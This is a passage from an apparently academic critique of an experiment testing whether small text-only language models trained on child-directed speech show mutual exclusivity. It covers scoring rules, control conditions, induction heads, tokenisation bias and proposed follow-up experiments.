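| Invented word only | there is a wug. the dax is the | 6.0 |
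| No context | the dax is the | 3.1 |
| Full context | there is a ball and a wug. the dax is the | 2.7 |
| Swapped order | there is a wug and a ball. the dax is the | 2.3 |
| Familiar word only | there is a ball. the dax is the | 0.7 |

The score is highest when the text contains the invented word but no ball. Nothing in that text has a familiar name, so the model has nothing to exclude, yet the score is more than twice as high as with the full context. If exclusion produced high scores, removing the ball should have lowered them. The same pattern appeared at every model size and training length, with average scores of 5.0 to 6.9 for the invented word alone and 2.0 to 3.3 for the full context.

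Cacioli's explanation is that each noun in the context makes similar words more probable, and the averages roughly fit this. Compared with no context, mentioning the wug raises the score by 2.9 and mentioning the ball lowers it by 2.4. If the two effects added up, a text with both would score about 3.6. Exclusion should push the score above that, but the actual scores are 2.7 and 2.3. This calculation is rough because counts of items don't add up exactly.

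It is less clear why "wug" makes "dax" more likely. Cacioli attributes this to their similar embeddings, but chose the copying method partly to keep the invented words from being systematically similar. Perhaps any rare noun makes other rare nouns more likely, or any opening sentence about something other than a ball would have the same effect. Cacioli could test these possibilities by replacing "wug" with a real rare noun, and then with a familiar one such as "cup", while still comparing "dax" with "ball".

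Cacioli recommends the same control for other tests of how models interpret language in context, such as whether a model takes "some" to mean "not all". If an effect survives without the context it supposedly depends on, it must have another cause. But an effect that disappears when the ball is removed might still come from repetition of the word "ball" rather than from any inference about the object.

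### What the score rewards

The low score for the full context doesn't show that the models do not apply mutual exclusivity, because the scoring rule compares "ball" with "dax", which is already the subject of the sentence. Predicting "dax" would produce "the dax is the dax", which hardly anyone would say. A reader who excluded the ball would expect "wug", but the rule ignores the probability of that word.

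Here are invented probabilities for a reader who excludes perfectly and for a model that merely repeats the latest noun.

| Next word | Reader who excludes the ball | Model that repeats "dax" |
|---|---|---|
| "wug" | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| "ball" | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "dax" | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Result under Cacioli's rule | Not consistent with exclusion | Consistent with exclusion |

The rule gets both cases wrong. It also treats repetition as a sign of exclusion, whereas in the test with familiar nouns, repetition is evidence against exclusion.

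The score of 0.7 for the familiar word alone is similarly weak evidence against the models, because "There is a ball. The dax is the" mentions only one object, which makes "ball" the sensible continuation. The chance level of 4 out of 8 is a poor baseline, since it assumes that a common noun and a copy of a rare one start out equally probable. The score of 3.1 without any context is a better one.

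Cacioli's five contexts therefore show that this score does not measure exclusion, but they do not show whether the models use exclusion. Comparing "wug" with "ball" would test this more directly, but it would still favour "ball", because "ball" is common in speech to children and "wug" has the embedding of a rare noun.

### Two invented words instead of one

A test with two invented words can remove that advantage, because neither is better known than the other. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) used this design to study what 17 language models infer from words such as "because" and "although". One of their texts is "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", from which a reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables.

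Brubaker and colleagues use a pair of invented words because, with only one, a model could attach any property in the text to that word simply because the two occur together. With two, the model has to choose between them. The researchers also counterbalanced the words so that each takes each role equally often. A model that favours "wug" whatever the text says will therefore do badly overall.

The models' conclusions were mostly right with words like "because", but no better than chance with words like "although". The models did better when the researchers replaced the invented things with real ones, presumably because they could then use information from their training. Invented words prevent that, which makes the test harder but its results easier to interpret.

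A text version of the novel-novel trial could use the same method. Given a text such as "there is a red thing and a blue thing. the red thing is a wug. the dax is", exclusion would favour "blue" over "red". The experimenter would run every combination, swapping "wug" with "dax" and "red" with "blue". Suppose that, before any effect of exclusion, a model gives "blue" a log probability 1 nat higher than "red", and that exclusion adds 0.3 nats to the colour of the unnamed thing. The unnamed thing's colour then leads by 1.3 nats when it is blue and trails by 0.7 nats when it is red. The average is 0.3 nats, the effect of exclusion.

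Counterbalancing the words does not control for their positions. In one of the texts in *COMPS*, the first sentence introduces a wug as a kind of robin, the second introduces a dax as a kind of penguin, and the last concludes that one of the two can fly. The researchers measured the probability of "can fly" after "a wug" and after "a dax". The phrase is the same both times, so the frequency of its words doesn't affect the comparison. When the sentence about the penguin came right before the conclusion, many of the larger autoregressive models did worse than chance. They tended to attribute flight to the dax, which had been mentioned more recently.

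The same tendency could look like mutual exclusivity. If the unnamed object always comes last, a model that links a new word with the most recently mentioned object will seem to rule out the earlier one. Experimenters therefore have to vary the order of the objects as well as the words.

### A model that earlier sentences do not affect

All of these designs assume that earlier sentences can change a model's prediction. Cacioli found that this was not true of BabyBERTa, the small masked model in the pilot, whose predictions for the hidden word differed by less than one in a million whatever came before.

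Cacioli attributes this to BabyBERTa's training. Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) trained the model only on single sentences, partly because longer inputs lowered its scores on grammar tests by one or two percentage points. This made sense for grammar, since a model can usually judge whether a sentence is grammatical without seeing the previous one. But it meant BabyBERTa could not learn that a sentence about a ball affects what comes next.

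This explanation may be incomplete. A network that has only processed single sentences hasn't learned to use an earlier sentence, but adding one should still change its predictions at least a little, perhaps erratically, because it hasn't learned to ignore the extra text either. A difference this close to zero could also mean that the earlier text never reached the model, or that the probabilities were tiny. Adding unrelated words before the sentence would be a quick way to check.

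Whatever its cause, BabyBERTa's result is not evidence about mutual exclusivity. The model would score almost exactly zero on the suppression test, which could be mistaken for an even balance between priming and suppression. The result also isn't evidence against masked models in general. Cacioli notes that a masked model trained on several sentences at a time might behave differently.

### Checks for a test in text

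Word frequency is one of two further problems that affect any comparison between different words. For their grammar tests, Huebner and colleagues chose word lists with nearly equal total frequencies in each of three training collections. They also calculated the score from always choosing the sentence with the more common words. A test of exclusion could report the same baseline, because a model that tends to choose common nouns will seem to favor familiar objects.

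The other is tokenisation, since an invented word may split into more tokens than a familiar noun. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how such splitting affects the probability a model gives a string. The program that builds a tokeniser's vocabulary adds candidates in ranked order until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size, so the last ones included closely resemble the first ones left out. Comparing strings on either side of that cutoff, Lesci and colleagues found that models give a string a higher probability when it is one token than when it is two.

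The difference reached 2.88 nats, a factor of about 17, in models with under 100 million parameters, and was around 1 nat in models with 850 million. Cacioli's models all have under 100 million parameters, and their priming with familiar nouns averaged at most 1.49 nats, so a careless choice of words could produce a difference larger than the effect under study. Cacioli avoided this by confirming that every scored word was a single token.

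The table lists six checks for a test of exclusion in text and how Cacioli's test with invented words fares on each.

| Check | What to do | Cacioli's test with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to context | Confirm that changing an earlier sentence changes the prediction | Passes, with scores from 0.7 to 6.0 |
| Known words | Ask about the familiar object by name | Cacioli reports no such test |
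| Frequency | Compare equally common words, or the same words in different texts | Fails, because it compares a common noun with a copy of a rare one |
| Tokenisation | Score only words that are single tokens | Passes |
| Order | Mention each object first in half of the texts | Passes, with similar scores for both orders |
| Removal of context | Take away the familiar object and see whether the effect disappears | Fails, because the score rises |

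The missing test with known words matters most when a model fails the test with invented words. Nortje and colleagues first confirmed that their network could tell a clock from an elephant before testing it on guitars. If a text-only model cannot work out that "the ball" is the red one, its answer about the dax is weak evidence about mutual exclusivity.

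## Why small text-only models repeat names instead of excluding them

In Cacioli's suppression test, naming the ball made "ball" more likely at every model size and training length. The models may have learned to repeat nouns from their training text, or the transformer architecture may make copying easy. They may also need referents or more text to learn exclusion. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and nobody has yet varied one while holding the others fixed.

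### Repetition in speech to children

A parent showing a toddler a ball tends to keep saying "ball". Cacioli counted how often the nine test nouns recurred in the training transcripts. After a mention, the same noun came back within three sentences 36.4 percent of the time on average, ranging from 30.6 percent for "dog" to 42.2 percent for "ball". A noun scattered at random across one sentence in a hundred would come back that soon only about 3 percent of the time. A model that raises the probability of a noun it has just processed therefore predicts this text well, and training reinforces this behavior.

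Contrasts between two names look rare by comparison, but counting them within single sentences probably misses most of them. Only 524 of the 893,989 sentences contain two of the nine nouns, and most of those are compounds such as "kitty cat". The sentences average under five words, so a parent telling two toys apart will usually need two sentences, as in "That's a ball. This one's a cup." The count also leaves out contrasts involving any other noun. A more useful count would compare how often a second "that's a" or "this is a" introduces a new noun with how often it repeats the last one, because the test presents that choice.

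Cacioli found that the nouns parents repeat most did not show more priming (rank correlation −0.15, *p* = 0.70), and a noun's overall frequency did not predict its priming either. If repetition in the text causes priming, the most repeated nouns might be expected to show the most. But this is only weak evidence against the corpus explanation, because with nine nouns a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and these nouns differ little in how often they recur.

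A model could also learn that nouns in general tend to be repeated, and apply this to all of them equally. Repetition in the training text would then cause priming even though each noun's own repetition rate made no difference. Cacioli similarly thinks that repetition explains the direction of the effect and that something else, possibly the other noun in the pair, explains its size. Priming averaged 2.10 nats when the prompt named a cup next to a book, but 0.42 nats when it named a dog next to a cat. Cacioli suggests that "puppy" and "kitty" may dilute the repetition of "dog" and "cat".

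It is also unclear how unusual speech to children is in this respect, because Cacioli gives no three-sentence figure for other kinds of text. In *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, Bunzeck and Padovani (2026) measured how much each speaker reuses the previous speaker's words. The score was only slightly higher in conversations with children up to three (0.24) than between adults (0.19). For pairs of adjacent words, the scores were 0.09 and 0.04, so children and their parents reuse phrases about twice as much as adults talking to each other. Neither score counts repetition within a turn, such as a parent saying "ball" three times, which is the kind that matters most here.

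### Copying from the context

Transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and of Cacioli's models, readily learn to copy from earlier text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) traced much of this ability to pairs of attention heads in different layers. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. After "Mrs Dursley", for example, a second "Mrs" makes "Dursley" more likely. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

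Copying also causes a characteristic mistake. Olsson and colleagues ran models on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, in which "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". The models became worse at predicting "Potter" after they developed induction heads, because they predicted "Dursley" again.

Cacioli's test makes the same mistake likely. In "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a", the last token is "a". Earlier in the text, "a" is followed by "ball" twice and "cup" once. In the baseline text, it is followed by each once. A model that predicted only from these counts would raise the probability of "ball" from 1/2 to 2/3, or by 0.29 nats. The average rises that Cacioli measured were two to five times larger, so simple counting doesn't fully explain them. An induction head might still explain them, because it need not give every earlier match the same weight.

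Ending the text with "look at the" instead of "this is a" would show how much of the priming comes from this match, because an induction head would have no earlier "the" to copy from. Any remaining priming would have to come from a more general tendency to reuse recent words. The 45 existing models would be enough to run this test.

A general tendency to favour words already in the text is plausible, because transformers seem to learn it before they learn which words go together. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each symbol depended on the one before. The models first treated all symbols as equally likely, then favoured those that were frequent in the current sequence, and later, quite suddenly, learned to use which symbols tended to follow which. A model at the middle stage would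 show priming for "ball", because the word occurs twice in the test text and once in the baseline.

### Whether small models train long enough to copy

Induction heads seem at first to need far more training than Cacioli's models had. Olsson and colleagues found that the heads appeared after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in models with at least two layers, and never in one-layer models. In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) gave models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters a short story in which Mary reads the same list of three nouns twice, and measured how much better the models predicted the list the second time. This improvement first appeared after about 1 billion tokens. By the end of training, it was nearly 100 percent in the larger models and about 80 percent in the two smallest.

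Cacioli's models processed only about 31 to 125 million tokens, counting repeated passes. But the number of tokens needed depends on how training is set up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that model size made no significant difference, while two settings predicted the point of emergence very closely:

tokens at emergence = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

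B is the number of text segments in each training update and C is the number of tokens in a segment. With smaller updates, induction heads form after fewer tokens. Cacioli used 32 segments of 128 tokens, so the formula gives about 574,000 × 8.9 × 6.3, or 32 million tokens. That is almost exactly five passes through the transcripts, the shortest training in the experiment. The models that trained for 10 or 20 passes should therefore have had time to develop them.

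This estimate is an extrapolation, because Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at least 50 million parameters, most of which they trained on a single pass through web text. Cacioli's largest model has 33.5 million parameters. Nobody has looked for induction heads in Cacioli's models. A standard check would be to give each model a random sequence of tokens twice and see whether, during the repeat, any head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. The estimate implies that the models trained for five passes were only just acquiring these heads, yet they already primed by 1.14 to 1.46 nats. Either the heads formed earlier than predicted or a simpler form of word reuse caused the priming.

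The architecture does not produce copying by itself. Aoyama and colleagues also trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a word recurred and how reliably the same word followed it when it did. When the same word followed only 10 percent of the time, induction heads never formed, however often the first word recurred. When 10 percent of all tokens were recurrences, the heads formed only if the same word followed at least 30 percent of the time. The corpus and architecture explanations are therefore closely connected, since a transformer learns to copy when copying helps it predict its training text.

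LSTMs, an older type of network that compresses everything it has read into a running summary, copy less well than transformers. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) compared the two in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*. The transformers could retrieve both the nouns in an earlier list and their order. The LSTM retrieved mainly the start of the list, only across short gaps, and did not retrieve the order. An LSTM trained on Cacioli's transcripts would be a useful comparison, although a single recent noun may be easy enough for it to retain.

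*When More Becomes Less* (2026) repeated a word up to 30 times and found that its probability after phrases such as "The word I keep thinking about is" typically rose and then fell. Phrases that called for a new word, such as "Changing the subject, the new word is", did not produce the largest fall in any of the four models, which suggests that the fall did not happen because the models expected a change of subject. This is a further reason for caution about Cacioli's suggestion that the best models respond less to extra repetitions because they have learned when parents move on to another topic.

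### The argument from missing referents

Cacioli thinks that referents may be the most important thing small text-only models lack. Mutual exclusivity is defined as matching new words with new referents, so a learner without referents has nothing to match words with. Cacioli supports this with Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum's 2007 Bayesian account of word learning. On Cacioli's reading, a learner in that account has to represent a set of distinct objects before it can work out which of them a word names.

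Defining exclusivity as something that requires referents can't explain why these models failed. Under that definition, no text-only model could have exclusivity, and training 45 models to test for it was unnecessary. The experiment is informative only if a fall in the probability of "ball" would have counted as evidence of exclusivity, in which case a text-only model could in principle have passed.

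Cacioli observes that every network reported to show exclusivity had referents of some kind, such as photographs or symbols for objects, whereas the 45 text-only models had none and showed only priming. Cacioli concludes that exclusivity may require referents.

The comparison is across studies, as Cacioli acknowledges, and those studies differ in much more than whether the models had referents. Nortje and colleagues' network, for example, learned to match spoken words with photographs and was tested on choosing a picture for a new word. Cacioli's models learned to predict the next token in transcripts, and the test measured the probability of a familiar word. None of the grounded networks was given the suppression test, so they might have shown priming on it too. Nobody had previously tested text-only models trained on speech to children, so it isn't surprising that all the earlier successes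 involved referents.

Referents are not sufficient for mutual exclusivity, because Gandhi and Lake's networks had them and still avoided the unnamed objects, although Cacioli cites their paper among the positive results. Oneață and colleagues describe the results of earlier models that matched written words with images as mixed. These findings are consistent with the claim that referents are necessary, but they show that networks can fail for reasons connected with training, so a text-only model's failure cannot by itself be attributed to its lack of referents.

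Text-only models lack a stable object for words to compete over, and on this point Cacioli's explanation is stronger than its critics might allow. A lack of competition between words, a factor Gulordava and colleagues found important, is unlikely to be the problem, because next-token prediction makes every word in the vocabulary compete for each position.

The most direct evidence against this explanation comes from GPT-2, the text-only model that does not repeat "John" in the sentence about the drink. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that, over 100,000 such sentences, the smallest version of GPT-2 gave the unrepeated name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time. Induction heads help detect the repetition, so the same kind of component that would make a small model repeat "ball" can help a better-trained one avoid repeating a name.

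This ability may not be limited to people's names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined the next larger version, GPT-2 Medium, using a task about coloured objects as its second example. It concluded that part of the same machinery performs a more general procedure for choosing from a list of options. The smallest GPT-2 did badly on the coloured-objects task, so the more general ability may need a larger model. Passing over an option is not the same as assuming that an object has only one name. But if the suppression test measures exclusivity, these results make it doubtful that a model needs images to pass.

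### Training on other text, or on more of it

Cacioli's models may also have learned from too little text, or from the wrong kind. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained the same GPT-2 architecture on four collections of equal size, about 10 million training tokens each: speech to children, conversation between adults, written text from the British National Corpus, and Wikipedia. They tested verbs, for instance by checking whether a model preferred "You can sit out here by me" to "You can try out here by me". When they shuffled the words within each training sentence, accuracy fell for all four collections, but less for the two spoken ones. They conclude that advantages researchers had credited to speech to children may be advantages of speech in general.

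They found that in speech to children, the number of different three-word sequences was 42 percent of the total, compared with 44 percent in adult conversation, 68 percent in the British National Corpus text and 72 percent in Wikipedia. By this measure, adults repeat themselves almost as much with each other as with children. However, the measure covers a whole collection, and an encyclopedia article can mention its subject repeatedly without repeating the same three words. Running the suppression test on models trained on each of these four collections would show whether priming differs between models trained on speech and models trained on writing.

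More text helps small models with some kinds of conversational inference, but the amounts in BabyLM may still be too small. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Askari and colleagues on whether models are sensitive to violations of Grice's rules of conversation. The models improved with scale, but those trained on 100 million words, about 25 times Cacioli's amount, still fell well short of children. The challenge's organisers also tried to replace some of their tests with prompts and concluded that models trained on so little data do not learn robustly from context. If that is right, Cacioli's models may have been unable to use a two-sentence scene properly for reasons unrelated to names.

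### What images have added so far

BabyLM's track for models trained on images as well as text seemed well suited to testing the effect of referents. However, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models. The only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the vision tests, while the two baselines scored 49.3 and 49.7. Choshen and colleagues merged the track into the text tracks for 2026, partly because it had attracted few entries.

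The baselines give little sign that images improve language learning at this scale. In the 2025 results, the two image-and-text baselines scored 55.8 and 54.7 on the language tests, and a plain GPT-2 trained on text scored 55.4. The comparison is rough because the models differ in architecture and training text. Charpentier and colleagues report that, outside the competition, Ganescu and colleagues beat the baselines in *Looking to Learn* (2025) and attributed the weak results of multimodal models partly to the challenge's rules, including its ready-made image embeddings.

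We can learn little about mutual exclusivity from these results, because none of the competition's tests measures it. The images also don't accompany the speech to children, so a model never receives a picture of the ball that a parent is talking about. Half of the 100 million words in the multimodal collection are captions and descriptions of photographs, many of them taken from web pages, and a model can learn from these what a ball looks like. The other half is text without pictures, including about 15 million words from CHILDES.

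Pairing speech with what the learner sees is harder still. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) trained models on video from head-worn cameras, in which the words often don't match what is in view. The models scored close to chance on a test of word knowledge, but the same architectures nearly matched a standard commercial-scale model when trained on well-matched captions. Training on both kinds of input also gave the separate text and image components little or no benefit, and often made them worse. Adding images therefore does not guarantee a model usable referents. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a new competition to encourage work on how images and other input can make language learning more efficient.

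### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One could test the argument from missing referents by training the same architecture on the same text three times, once with matching images, once with the same images randomly reassigned to other captions, and once without images. Comparing the first two models would show whether any change comes from the referents or just from the additional input. BabyLM's image-and-text collection would be a reasonable starting point, as long as the model without images is also trained on the captions. Training it on BabyLM's separate text-only collection would change the text as well as remove the images.

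All three models could then be tested for suppression, first with text alone. If only the model trained with matching images suppressed "ball", referents during training would be enough to produce the effect. If that model suppressed "ball" only when it was also given a picture of the ball and the cup, it would need the referents when predicting. Cacioli's claim is about what a model can learn from different kinds of input, so the first result would support it more directly.

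Researchers could test the effect of repetition by altering the transcripts. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training segments that contained a repeated word pair while keeping the size of the updates the same. Padovani and colleagues replaced words with others of the same grammatical type and similar frequency. This second method would suit individual nouns. An experimenter could choose half of a hundred common nouns at random and, whenever one of them recurred within three sentences, replace the later mention with a different noun, leaving repetitions of the other half intact. If models learn separately how often each noun recurs, the altered nouns should prime less. If they learn a general habit of reusing nouns, priming should weaken about equally for both halves, compared with a model trained on the original transcripts. Random assignment and a hundred nouns would make this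 far more informative than a correlation across nine. Because some replacements would produce odd conversations, a control model should be trained on transcripts with the same number of replacements, made where no noun was repeated.

Testing the effect of larger text corpora is the easiest of these experiments, because many of the models already exist. The Pythia models that Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak used all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and their developers saved copies throughout training. Running the suppression test on them could show whether priming turns into suppression as a model gets larger or trains for longer. The table lists the result to expect if each explanation is the main cause.

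| Change | Repetition in the text | Ease of copying in transformers | Missing referents | Too little text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add matching images | Priming remains | Priming remains | Suppression appears | Priming remains |
| Reduce repetition | Priming weakens | Priming remains unless the models no longer learn to copy | No suppression | No suppression |
| Use an LSTM | Priming remains | Priming weakens | No suppression | No suppression |
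| Use far more text, without images | Depends on repetition in the new text | Priming remains | No suppression at any size | Suppression appears |

The strongest evidence against Cacioli's explanation would be a large text-only model that suppresses names instead of repeating them. A defender could reply that such a model has learned about objects indirectly, from the enormous number of sentences that describe them. But if so, text can supply the referents the test requires, and four million words of speech to children were not enough.
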